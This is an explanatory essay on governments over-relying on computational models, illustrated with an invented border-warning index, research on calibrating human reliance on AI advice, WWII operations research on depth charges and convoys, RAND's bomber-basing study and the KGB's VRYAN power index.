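# Over-trusted computational models in national security and public crises

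## What counts as trusting a model too much

A model is a fixed procedure, usually a computer program, that turns data and assumptions into a score, a warning, a projection or a recommendation. Governments have used models in wars, nuclear alerts, epidemics and industrial accidents since the Second World War, often because officials had to decide before they could know what they were facing. Some of these models were less reliable than they looked. Over-reliance means giving a model's output more weight in a decision than its demonstrated reliability warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less.

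The best-known cases in national security are the operations research of the Second World War and a later study of bomber bases by RAND, an American research corporation; the KGB's VRYAN program, which scored Soviet strength against American strength; body counts and the Hamlet Evaluation System in the Vietnam War; and the false alarms of nuclear early-warning systems. The best-known cases in public crises are the epidemic models of 2020 and the use of SPEEDI, a Japanese system for predicting the spread of radioactive material, during the 2011 Fukushima accident. Popular accounts of such cases often skip a step, usually the one between a computer's output and what somebody did about it. An invented example shows all the steps.

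### From measurement to decision

Suppose a small country shares a river border with a stronger neighbour, and its defence ministry wants early warning of an attack. The ministry's analysts cannot observe the neighbour's intentions, so they look for indicators, which are observable signs taken as evidence of something that cannot be observed directly. They choose three: supplies moving to the neighbour's border army, cancelled leave among its officers, and stocks of blood in hospitals near the river.

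Supplies are also hard to count, but a camera at a bridge can count lorries. The nightly number of lorries then becomes a proxy measure, a quantity counted in place of the one that matters. The first error can enter here, because the proxy may not match what it stands for. If half of the lorries in autumn carry sugar beet, even a correct count of lorries is a misleading measure of supplies. *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025), the British government's manual on the quality of analysis, warns that such surrogate data add to the uncertainty already in the data. It advises analysts to explore a proxy's effect and to reconsider the proxy if the result depends heavily on it.

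Next comes the model. The analysts convert each measurement into a score from 0 to 100 and combine the scores into an index, a single number made by weighting and adding many unlike measurements. Lorries get half the weight, cancelled leave three tenths and blood stocks two tenths. On a night in October the scores are 80, 60 and 40:

index = (0.5 × 80) + (0.3 × 60) + (0.2 × 40) = 66

The ministry treats any index above 60 as a warning of attack. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in a report for the European Commission, noted that a summary figure can be easier to interpret than the trends in many separate indicators, but that a badly built one may mislead. The error to look for at this link is an assumption without evidence, and the ministry's weights are a guess. Sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the output changes when inputs or assumptions change, shows how much the warning depends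 on those weights. With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the index for the same night is 58, and there is no warning. With the original weights but without the beet lorries, the lorry score falls to 40 and the index to 46.

For the history of crises, it is useful to define "model" widely enough to include a weighted sum, because a minister can trust one too much just as easily as a simulation. American bank regulators use a narrower definition, which may suit a bank. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) reserves the word for complex quantitative methods and excludes simple arithmetic, along with rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance also leaves generative AI out of its scope, as too new and fast-changing.

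The program also calculates that the neighbour's army will hold thirty days of fuel by 1 December if lorries keep crossing at the present rate. This is a scenario projection, a statement of what would follow if stated assumptions held. It is not a forecast, which is a claim about what will happen, such as that the neighbour will attack in December. If the harvest ends and the traffic drops, the fuel will never arrive, but the projection will still have followed correctly from its assumption. Apart from plain error, the problem with outputs is false certainty. The ministry's program prints 66 with no range, although doubt about the lorries alone could move the figure by twenty points.

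The analyst's four-page note mentions the beet, but the minister's briefing is a single slide that reads "66 per cent chance of attack by December". The slide presents a score as a probability and a projection as a forecast, and it omits the caveat about the beet. Briefings typically go wrong by leaving out caveats, and briefings on indexes are especially prone to this. The OECD, which publishes composite indexes of its own, concedes that users often misinterpret them because they cannot see how the indexes were made. *The AQuA Book* says the analyst must describe the limits of the analysis, and the commissioner, the person who asked for it, should understand and apply those limits. It also requires a check by someone independent of the analyst.

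Finally the minister calls up the reserves. Even if the slide were perfect, this could be a misuse of the index, because the analysts designed it to help them decide when to send extra patrols. A false alarm about patrols does little harm, but a call-up may frighten the neighbour into mobilising too. The Federal Reserve says in its guidance that even a sound model with accurate outputs carries high risk if people misapply it. Bigelow and Davis (2003), in *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models*, a RAND summary on military planning, also tie a model's validity to the purpose it is used for.

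### Reliance measured against a record

The weight that the border index deserves depends on its validation, the check of a model's outputs against outcomes that its makers did not use to build it. Suppose that the analysts set aside twenty years of records, or 240 months, in which the neighbour attacked once. The index rose above 60 in twelve of those months, including the month of the attack. The base rate, which is how often an event occurs before considering any particular evidence, is 1 in 240 for any given month. After a warning, the figure is 1 in 12. An attack is therefore twenty times as likely after a warning as in an average month, but eleven warnings in twelve are still false. A single attack is also too little data to estimate either rate reliably.

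People use the word "validation" more loosely than this. *The AQuA Book* uses it for any check that an analysis suits its users and its purpose. The bank regulators call the comparison with real results "outcomes analysis" and treat it as one component of validation, alongside a review of the model's design and continued monitoring. Military modellers have a much weaker procedure called face validation. The Dupuy Institute's *face validation* (2019) describes this as, in effect, asking one or more knowledgeable or senior people whether the model looks good. Its writer, who had managed or created more than six validation databases, had never seen a report of a face validation.

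Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, judged the central models of combat analysis to be almost entirely unvalidated and thought most of them could never be adequately validated. He nevertheless identified six legitimate uses for such models. An untested model may therefore be a good aid to thought, but its output does not warrant as much weight as a tested model's.

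People can rely on a model more or less than its record supports, and the same output can lead to either error. Suppose a warning of invasion is right one time in twelve. A minister who orders a first strike because of it relies on it far too much, while one who refuses to pay for an extra patrol relies on it too little, since a one-in-twelve chance of invasion easily justifies a cheap precaution. Engineers met both errors long before the current wave of AI. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

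Trusting a model too much differs from relying on it too much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may distrust a system but rely on it anyway because they have no alternative. The review also found that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure appropriate reliance.

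The most common definition in that literature judges each decision by its result. A person over-relies by accepting advice that turns out to be wrong and under-relies by rejecting advice that turns out to be right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and argue against it. Under this definition, consulting the best doctor in the world would be inappropriate if the treatment happened to fail. A bank that followed the same advice about two identical loan applicants would have relied on it appropriately for the one who repaid and too much for the one who defaulted. Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-graded standard, under which people should follow the adviser they can expect to do better. If a person is right 60 per cent of the time and a machine 99.999 per cent, an unsure person should follow the machine, even though it will occasionally be wrong.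 The same reasoning applies to leaders. A bad outcome alone does not show that they over-relied on a model, and the minister who struck first on a one-in-twelve warning would have been reckless even if an attack had been on its way.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put a similar standard into mathematics. Their reliance level is

γ = Pr(a = y<sub>AI</sub> | y<sub>AI</sub> ≠ y<sub>H</sub>)

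where a is the final decision, y<sub>AI</sub> the machine's recommendation and y<sub>H</sub> the person's own. It is the probability that the person sides with the machine when the two disagree. A person over-relies if γ is higher than it would be for a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Say that the minister and the index disagree in ten different months, and that a rational minister would side with the index in four of them. Siding with it in eight is over-reliance. But a minister could also side with it in four months and pick the wrong four. To keep these failures apart, the paper splits the total loss in two:

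reliance loss = (R − R<sub>m</sub>) / Δ

discrimination loss = (R<sub>m</sub> − B) / Δ

R is the rational decision-maker's expected payoff, R<sub>m</sub> is the best payoff available to someone who follows the machine exactly as often as the real person did, and B is the payoff the real person got. The unit, Δ, is R minus the payoff from always following either the person or the machine, whichever is better on average. Reliance is measured in payoffs because a deviation from the ideal level doesn't always matter. If the minister and the index were both guessing, every level of reliance would do equally badly.

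### Four questions for an alleged case

Nobody can estimate γ for a leader who faced one crisis once. What the historical record can supply is answers to four plainer questions.

1. Was the model in working use when the leader made the decision?
2. Was its output wrong, or more certain than the evidence allowed?
3. Did the output change the decision?
4. Was better evidence available at the time?

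A model can exist without being in working use, for example as a prototype, a published paper, or a program whose results nobody senior read. If the border index was running only on one analyst's computer in October, the minister cannot have over-relied on it. If officials could have consulted a finished model but did not, that may be a case of under-reliance.

If a model's warnings are right one time in twelve, a peaceful December does not show that its warning was wrong. A scenario projection deserves criticism if its assumptions were unreasonable given the evidence at the time, or if they held and the predicted result did not follow, but not merely because events took another course. It also matters which version reached the leader. The analyst's four pages were accurate but the slide was misleading, so the briefing is more at fault than the model.

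The hardest thing to establish is usually whether the output changed the decision. In experiments, researchers record a person's judgement before and after showing them the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the results as follows.

| First judgement | Advice | Final decision | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps own judgement | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
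| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps own judgement | Incorrect self-reliance |

These names classify reliance by outcome, which has the drawbacks that Fok and Weld describe. The table also has no row for a person whose first judgement already agreed with the advice, because nobody can then infer reliance, and this gap matters for history. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two measures of the change in judgement: the "switch fraction", which is how often people drop their first answer for the machine's, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards the machine's answer on a continuous scale. A minister who meant to call up 1,000 reservists, received a recommendation of 5,000 and called up 4,000 has moved three quarters of the way towards the advice. Leaders seldom record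 their first judgement, so the evidence has to come from dated drafts, minutes and diaries. If the minister had signed the order the day before the briefing, the index would have served only for legitimation, which is the use of a model to justify a decision somebody favoured on other grounds.

The better evidence must have been available "at the time", so hindsight doesn't count. Suppose a border guard had opened two of the lorries that week and reported that they carried beet. If the ministry had that report, the minister or the staff could have corrected the index, and their failure to look may be a case of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and stop searching for evidence against it. If there was no such report, and the generals' own guesses had a worse record than the index, a limited precaution was reasonable even though no attack came.

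The same four questions apply to each case below. If the answer to all four is yes, the charge of over-reliance is strong. The charge fails if the model was not in use or if the decision would have been the same without it. It is weaker, but may still hold, if the leader had nothing better to rely on.

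## Analysis checked against results: wartime operations research and the RAND basing study

Operations research, called operational research in Britain, is the scientific study of military operations to help commanders improve them. During the Second World War, its practitioners could often check their advice against the results, which many later modellers could not do.

The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes how the practice spread. In September 1939 the RAF placed a group of radar scientists at Fighter Command's headquarters. By the end of 1941 Bomber Command and Coastal Command, which flew patrols over the sea, had their own sections. The physicist Patrick Blackett founded the Coastal Command section in June 1941, and Lancaster University lists physicists, mathematicians, communications experts, physiologists and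 biologists among his staff. One of Blackett's papers inspired the US Navy to set up a group to study submarine warfare in 1942. According to the *ORG Summary Report* (1945), fieldwork took up more than half of that group's effort in its first year, and its staff rotated between the field and a central office in Washington.

An operations research section worked inside the headquarters whose operations it studied. Its analysts took a narrow question, such as why air attacks so rarely sank submarines, and collected the crews' reports. They worked out which factor mattered most, proposed a change, and used later reports to check whether results had improved. Without that access, a good analysis could easily be ignored. The Naval Review's *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* describes a Lieutenant Commander Appleyard, an electrical engineer in peacetime, whose mathematical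 analysis of convoy defence was published early in 1918 but led to no action.

Access also let the scientists find their own questions. A Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War* quotes Blackett as observing that the analysts usually found the vital problems themselves, instead of receiving them from the operational staffs. Some commanders resented this. Air Marshal John Slessor, who opposed the scientists' proposal to move bombers to submarine patrols, wrote that the scientists "must stick to their lasts".

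### Depth charges against U-boats

An aircraft attacking a U-boat, a German submarine, dropped a row of depth charges that sank and then exploded. A charge could destroy a submarine only within its lethal radius, measured in experiments as 15 to 20 feet for the standard 250-pound charge. In the first two years of the war, crews usually set their charges to explode at a depth of 100 to 150 feet, or after a delay of one second.

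E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, analysed the attacks up to August 1941. According to the Air Ministry, he found that about 1 per cent of attacks had definitely sunk a U-boat, 2.5 per cent had probably sunk one, and another 15 per cent had done some damage. He also found that in about 40 per cent of attacks the U-boat was still in view when the aircraft struck, or had disappeared less than 15 seconds earlier.

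Williams based his argument on how quickly a crew lost track of a diving submarine. If a U-boat had been under water for some time, the crew could not tell where it was, so even a charge set to the right depth would probably miss. If the U-boat was on or near the surface, the crew knew where to aim, but a charge exploding 100 feet down was too deep to do much harm. The deep setting therefore suited the targets that crews were least likely to hit. Williams estimated that a partly visible or just-submerged U-boat was potentially about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for more than 15 seconds.

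A paper of December 1939 had already made the point about surfaced U-boats, and Coastal Command's air staff agreed that these were the ones to attack. Williams added a count of how often crews met them. Even then the remedy took almost a year, because no available pistol, the device that set off the charge, worked at less than 100 feet. One that worked at 25 feet appeared in July 1942. Coastal Command later ordered that setting, the shallowest, in its Tactical Instruction 41.

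The section also looked at the size of the blast. The chance that part of a U-boat lies inside the lethal sphere grows with the cube of the radius, so a 20 per cent larger radius raises it by about 75 per cent (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). The analysts therefore pressed for stronger explosives. But killing a surfaced U-boat with a charge exploding 100 feet down would have required a far larger increase, which, according to Lancaster University, proved impractical. Depth charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive, became available in April 1942.

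The share of attacks on visible U-boats that proved lethal rose from 2 or 3 per cent in 1941 to about 40 per cent in 1944. Only part of this improvement can be credited to the depth setting. HistoryNet's popular account, set among the American analysts, says that a change from 75 feet to 25 "instantly" made air attacks five times as lethal. In the British case, Torpex arrived three months before the shallow pistol, and a better bombsight followed in 1943. The historian Colin F. Baxter gives the Torpex charge much of the credit for making Coastal Command's aircraft effective, and the scientists claimed only a share of the improvement. The geometry behind the shallow setting is sound, but the figures do not show how many of the extra kills came from it.

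Results also showed that the analysts were sometimes wrong. They promoted a low-level bombsight that failed in service, partly because it allowed for only one predetermined height. In 1941 they were pessimistic about another design, the Mark III, which from mid-1943 proved to be the only successful visual sight for low bombing. Crews who judged by eye when to release sank more U-boats than crews who used a bombsight.

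A formula helped the section to notice when conditions had changed:

u = a × h × S × D

Here u is the number of U-boats that aircraft sight, a their average speed, h the hours they fly, S the effective width of the strip they search, and D the number of surfaced U-boats per unit of area. In an invented example, aircraft fly 1,000 hours at 120 knots and effectively search a strip five nautical miles wide. They cover 600,000 square nautical miles, and with one surfaced U-boat in every 10,000 they should make 60 sightings. If they make only 30, either half of the expected U-boats are staying submerged or the crews are missing half of those on the surface. The Admiralty could often use radio direction-finding and other information to estimate how many U-boats were crossing the Bay of Biscay, which gave the analysts an independent figure to compare with the sightings.

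### How large a convoy should be

Merchant ships crossed the Atlantic in convoys, groups that sailed together under the protection of warships called escorts. Convoy planners had to decide whether to sail many small convoys or fewer large ones. If each of n ships needs an area s of sea, a roughly circular convoy covers an area ns, and the perimeter that the escorts must guard is

P = 2√(πns)

The perimeter therefore grows with the square root of the number of ships. If four convoys of 20 ships with six escorts each are merged into one convoy of 80 ships with 24 escorts, the large convoy has twice the perimeter of a small one but four times the escorts, so each mile of perimeter has twice the protection. Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025), in *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, set out two further assumptions in the wartime argument. A U-boat's chance of getting through is inversely proportional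 to the density of escorts, and once inside it sinks about the same number of ships whatever the size of the convoy. Under these assumptions, ships in the large convoy are twice as safe for the same number of attempted attacks.

American naval analysts compared reasoning of this kind with the record. In *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* they first estimated how much safer a ship was in a convoy than alone. Fewer groups at sea meant fewer chances for a U-boat to find one, though a large group was visible from further away. They took the range of detection to grow with the cube root of the number of ships, so that

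contacts with convoys / contacts with the same ships sailing alone = n<sup>1/3</sup> / n = n<sup>−2/3</sup>

For a convoy of 30 ships, the predicted loss rate was about one tenth of the rate for ships sailing alone. The analysts guessed that U-boats would reach a firing position half as often against a convoy but sink twice as many ships when they did, so the ratio stayed at one tenth. Actual losses in the American zone in early 1942 were 4 per cent a month in convoy and 20 per cent for ships sailing alone, a ratio of one fifth. The analysts suggested that the gap between the predicted and actual ratios came from wolf packs, groups of U-boats that gathered around a convoy once one of them had found it. They also warned that even rough agreement between the two ratios did not prove that they had the mechanism right.

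They had better data on convoy size. They studied 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943 and counted the ships lost from each while in convoy.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Average losses per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A convoy lost about one ship regardless of its size. The largest convoys had about three times as many ships as the smallest, so each ship in them ran about a third of the risk. The large convoys in this sample had hardly any more escorts, so their screens were thinner. They were safer because a U-boat could sink only a limited number of ships in one attack. Pooling escorts would have protected them further, and separate figures on wolf-pack attacks suggest how much difference that might make. Each U-boat sank an average of 0.88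 ships against one to four escorts, but only 0.34 against ten to fifteen.

The analysts then calculated that a ship in a 90-ship convoy would face about a tenth of the danger it would in a 30-ship one, by multiplying the reductions for convoy size, escorts and air cover (0.56 × 0.55 × 0.30 ≈ 0.09). This estimate deserves less weight than the threefold difference in the table because it is a projection for convoys larger than any in the sample and treats the three effects as independent. The analysts conceded that even the recorded losses were too few for "unquestionable statistical significance".

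They also considered how much cargo the convoys delivered, which a count of sinkings alone would have missed. A ship waiting in port for a larger convoy to assemble is safe but carries nothing. In one of their examples, waiting lengthens a ship's stay in port from 15 days to 20, while its time at sea stays at 10 days, so it delivers about a sixth less cargo in a given time. In a study of American coastal trade, they found that convoyed ships carried only 69 per cent of what the same ships could have carried sailing alone. Even with losses of 20 per cent a month at sea, compared with 4 per cent in convoy, ships sailing alone would have delivered more cargo in total for the first six or seven months.

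The case for large convoys also depended on U-boat tactics. Commanders usually tried to slip through the escorts and fire at individual ships from close range. In September 1940 the Royal Navy's anti-submarine staff considered what would happen if they instead stayed about 8,000 yards from the convoy's centre and fired salvos at the convoy as a whole. The escort screen would then matter much less, and a large convoy would be a denser target. Quadrupling a convoy's size would double each ship's vulnerability instead of halving it. Lloyd and colleagues tested the idea in a computer simulation of convoy SC107, which lost 15 ships to a pack of 14 U-boats in November 1942. Salvo attacks sank 1.81 ships per U-boat in the simulation, compared with 1.07 in the real battle, but the simulation assumed that the escorts would not notice the U-boats in time. The Germans never adopted the tactic. If they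 had, the Admiralty would have seen the change in its loss reports and could have gone back to smaller convoys.

### RAND and the vulnerable bombers

In the summer of 1951, RAND analysts began a study for the US Air Force on where to base the bombers of Strategic Air Command, the force that would attack the Soviet Union in an atomic war. They had no loss reports to draw on. According to RAND, it sped up the work in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, finished it in 1953 and briefed it widely to the Air Staff and the commands. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (R-266; Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), followed in April 1954 and compared ways of basing the force planned for 1956 to 1961.

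Their starting point was an earlier Air Force plan. About 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions would spend peacetime on bases in the United States. Once war began, most of them would move to a system of about 70 bases overseas and fight from there. The study compared this plan with four types of system:

1. Bombers fight from advanced bases overseas, close to the Soviet Union.
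2. Bombers fight from intermediate bases overseas, further back.
3. Bombers fight from the United States and refuel in the air from tankers.
4. Bombers fight from the United States and land briefly at overseas bases to refuel.

The comparison depended on four distances from the base: to the targets, to good entry points into Soviet defences, to the source of supplies, and to the places from which Soviet bombers could attack. A base near the targets shortened flights but was also easier for Soviet bombers to reach.

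The cost calculations mostly concerned the flight to the target. Without refuelling, a B-47 could reach targets up to 1,750 nautical miles away, but the targets were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from the American bases. With tankers, a B-47 system reaching 3,600 miles cost three times as much as the unrefuelled one, and one reaching 5,200 miles cost ten times as much. Refuelling at an overseas base was far cheaper. It added about 15 per cent to the three-year cost of a bomber wing in the United States, not counting the costs of defending the base and of expected damage. For a summer campaign to destroy 80 per cent of a set of Soviet industrial targets, refuelling in the air cost 3.2 times as much as refuelling on the ground.

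To calculate the bases' vulnerability, the analysts estimated how many bombers the Soviet Union could send, how many would get past the defences, what would be on each base when the bombs fell, how much of it they would destroy and how far the damage would stop operations. If the Soviet Union assigned 120 atomic bombs to bases in the United States, a single mass raid could destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the medium bombers under the defences planned for 1956. With enough warning for the aircraft to leave, the loss fell below 20 per cent. Overseas bases would rarely have enough warning, and a small number of bombs there could destroy most of the aircraft that had survived the attack on the United States.

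Wohlstetter and colleagues therefore recommended the fourth system. Bombers would stop at overseas bases only briefly to refuel, so an attack there would catch few of them. At home, the Air Force needed better radar warning and faster evacuation. The analysts proposed triggering the evacuation automatically when a statistical count of unidentified aircraft passed a threshold, set low enough to exercise the force two or three times a year. They wanted to separate evacuation from the plan for attack, so that a false alarm would mostly just waste fuel and disrupt sleep.

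By the time the report appeared, the Air Force was already moving in this direction. It had adopted refuelling bases for some of its medium bomber wings, and its earlier plan for heavy bombers had used a similar method. RAND's role in these changes is open to dispute. It could have had a large influence, since the briefings came before the final report. But Wohlstetter and colleagues attributed the changes to the growing Soviet stockpile of atomic weapons, and they stressed that the Air Force already had many elements of their preferred system. A historian would need Air Force plans from before the first briefing to settle the question.

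The other weak point was the Soviet side of the calculation. "We have no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956," the analysts wrote. So they ran a sensitivity analysis, varying the number of bombs per base and the chance of delivering them, and found that overseas operating bases looked worse as Soviet strength grew. But their objection to those bases did not depend wholly on Soviet strength. Fighting from overseas added more than 50 per cent to the peacetime cost of a wing, so refuelling bases were much cheaper even if nobody attacked them. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952) had noted in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, however, that a force overseas might fly more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period. Against a weak enemy, the higher strike rate might have been worth the extra cost.

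### What the basing study could not learn

In the war against the U-boats, Williams and his colleagues had feedback within weeks or months, a goal they could count, and operators whose experience could prove them wrong. Quantitative advice fared worse without these advantages. In the 1942 dispute over bombing German cities, experts could not agree on what the bombing would achieve, and Robert McNamara's analysts in Vietnam had plenty of numbers but no reliable measure of success.

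No war ever tested the basing study, so it lacked the most important kind of feedback. The Air Force could have corrected parts of the analysis by timing an evacuation drill or adding up the bill for a refuelling base. No exercise could show how many bombers would survive a Soviet raid. Wohlstetter and colleagues reported that a separate team had confirmed their findings on the vulnerability of bases in the United States, but that check was also a calculation. The absence of an attack does not show whether the estimates were right, because the new bases may have deterred the Soviet Union, or the Soviet Union may never have meant to attack.

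The basing study's goal could be measured on paper as the destruction that the force could still inflict after being attacked, for a given budget. This measure left out the other purposes of overseas bases. When a General Smith later defended the bases' importance, Wohlstetter replied in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* that he considered them indispensable. He wrote that he had discussed only one of their functions at length, support for the deterrent force. A convoy planner facing a similar complaint could have used tonnage figures, but there was no common unit for deterrence and the goodwill of allies.

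Air Force officers did contradict the analysts. The paper on strike rates took up a concern that the Air Force gave great weight and that RAND's formal campaign analyses had mostly neglected. A Coastal Command pilot who distrusted a bombsight could prove his point by sinking a U-boat without it, but the Air Force officers had never fought an atomic war, and neither had the analysts. The officers knew more than RAND about flying and maintaining bombers, but no more about how a Soviet surprise attack would go.

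Further analysis showed that the study's conclusions would soon be out of date. In *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (1954), Wohlstetter and Hoffman, two of the study's analysts, warned that the defences recommended for the 1950s would be "entirely ineffective" against an intercontinental missile that arrived with almost no warning. They thought the Soviet Union might have such a missile by the end of the decade.

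On this evidence, the Air Force did not over-rely on R-266. Nobody has shown that the study alone changed the Air Force's plans, and there was no combat record to consult instead. The main recommendations were reasonable precautions under uncertainty, since they cost less than the alternatives and would have been useful against a fairly wide range of Soviet attacks. The estimate that a raid would destroy 75 to 85 per cent of the bombers did not warrant as much trust as the convoy figures, and a commander who treated it as a forecast would have relied on it too much.

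## A weighted index of national power: the KGB's VRYAN program

RAND's analysts tried to calculate what a Soviet surprise attack would do to American bombers. In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began studying when the United States would be strong enough to consider a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. This work was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", or RYaN without the word for "surprise".

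The name VRYAN covered two activities. One was a power index, a computer model that relied on economists and national statistics to compare the overall strength of the Soviet Union and the United States and express the result as a single number. The other was an indicator search, in which intelligence officers around the world looked for signs that the United States and its NATO allies were preparing to attack, including by watching car parks and blood banks. It is easy to confuse the two, and much of the argument about VRYAN depends on which one a writer means.

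### The power index

The main description of the index comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret study by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015. The Board, an independent advisory body, had read hundreds of documents and interviewed American and British officials. According to the study, military and economic specialists developed the model in the mid-1970s to measure the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the balance of military, economic and political power, and the KGB had it running before the end of the decade. The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the committee of party leaders that ruled the country, that it could no longer assess the balance without a computer.

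The program held 40,000 weighted elements and recalculated the balance as new data came in. The Board did not know what the individual elements were, but had heard that they reflected the factors Soviet planners considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered the data. The State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves.

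The model set the combined power of the United States at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of that figure. The Politburo reportedly received the results once a month.

| Soviet power (United States = 100) | Meaning, according to the Board |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The calculated value by 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

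Some KGB officials at first hoped that technical progress would improve the Soviet position, but the index fell. If it dropped below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The Board also repeats a claim that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of the index falling below 40. The source of this claim is redacted in the declassified text, so outsiders cannot judge its reliability.

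The Board gives no formula for the index, but an invented one with three factors shows how much the result could depend on the weights. Like the border index, it is a weighted sum. Suppose that Soviet strength is 90% of American strength in nuclear forces, 50% in industrial output and 20% in technology. Three analysts could agree on these scores but disagree about the weights.

| Analyst's opinion | Forces | Output | Technology | Index |
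|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing weapons matter most | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 64 |
| Output and technology matter equally | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 46 |
| Technology matters most | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 39 |

The first and third analysts are rating the same country on the same day, but by the KGB's thresholds the first analyst's index makes it safe and the third's puts it in critical danger. Moving weight from one factor to another changes the index by the weight moved times the difference between the two factors' scores. Shifting 0.1 from forces to technology therefore lowers the index by 0.1 × (90 − 20) = 7 points. The Board reports a value for 1984 that was only five points above the critical line.

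If all 40,000 elements had equal weight, a 50-point error in one would move the total by only about a thousandth of a point. But errors that many elements share do not cancel out. If the specialists had found 20,000 economic statistics to enter and only 5,000 military ones, equal weights would have made the economy count four times as much as the armed forces, even if nobody had meant it to.

Because the index measured relative power, it could also fall while the Soviet Union was growing stronger. If Soviet power grew by 1 per cent a year and American power by 3 per cent, an index of 45 would fall to 40 in about six years. That would look like a growing risk of nuclear war, even if neither side had changed its military plans.

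### Would superiority have invited an attack?

The KGB's analysts assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever gained decisive overall superiority. They could not use the model to test this assumption, because its thresholds already depended on it. Nobody could have worked out from past cases that 60 was safe and 40 was not, because the United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union.

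Soviet leaders had reasons to worry. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Miles draws on archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and describes how the German surprise attack of 1941 haunted the generation in command. The United States was also developing missiles accurate enough to threaten Soviet missile silos and command posts, and in March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to defend against missiles. Warsaw Pact leaders feared that American missiles would one day be able to destroy most of the Soviet arsenal, and that the new defence would stop any missiles that survived.

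An index of national power is a poor proxy for that danger. The Soviet Union's ability to retaliate depended on how many of its warheads would survive an attack and reach their targets, and currency reserves had little effect on that. Industrial output and manpower help decide wars that last years, but they would matter less in a nuclear exchange, which might be over in hours.

The Board cites a more relevant calculation from American intelligence simulations, which it thought approximated the KGB's model. The simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads needed for their wartime objectives. The Board concluded that the KGB's model would have shown the Soviet Union to be highly vulnerable. But a quarter of 6,100 is about 1,500 warheads, which would be a powerful reason not to attack. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief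 of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in September 1983 that the defender would always have enough weapons left to do "unacceptable damage". He may have been writing to deter Washington, but his argument contradicts the idea that general superiority would make a first strike attractive.

Inferring American intentions from American superiority is even less reliable. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them against the Soviet Union. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later used Pearl Harbor as his example of a surprise attack, but Japan had a much smaller economy than the United States when it attacked.

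Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB until 1982 and then led the Soviet Union, seems to have expressed both views within a few months. In May 1981, according to the Board, he told a KGB conference that the new American administration was preparing for war and that a nuclear first strike was possible. In July, as Miles found in the East German archives, he told Erich Mielke, the head of the Stasi, East Germany's security service, that the Americans were preparing for war but not willing to start one. They wanted superiority, he said, so that they could declare checkmate without fighting. On the second view, a falling index was a warning of American political pressure, and a pre-emptive strike would have been a disastrous response.

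### The search for signs of an attack

At the same conference in May 1981, Andropov made strategic military intelligence the KGB's top priority. A special institute within the KGB had until November to work out what officers abroad should look for. Some officers thought this deadline led to badly conceived instructions. In February 1983 the KGB sent a standing assignment to its residencies, or stations, in NATO countries. The assignment included an estimate that a NATO strike would come seven to ten days after the preliminary decision to attack. Officers had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing.

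The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), which survives in the Stasi's files, shows how the search was meant to work. The catalogue covers politics, military activity, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. Each part breaks a broad task into measures, and the measures into observable signs. One task was to discover a political decision to attack. An extraordinary meeting of the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, was a measure that might reveal such a decision. Signs of such a meeting included former presidents arriving in Washington, many official cars parked at the White House, and the president meeting journalists less often.

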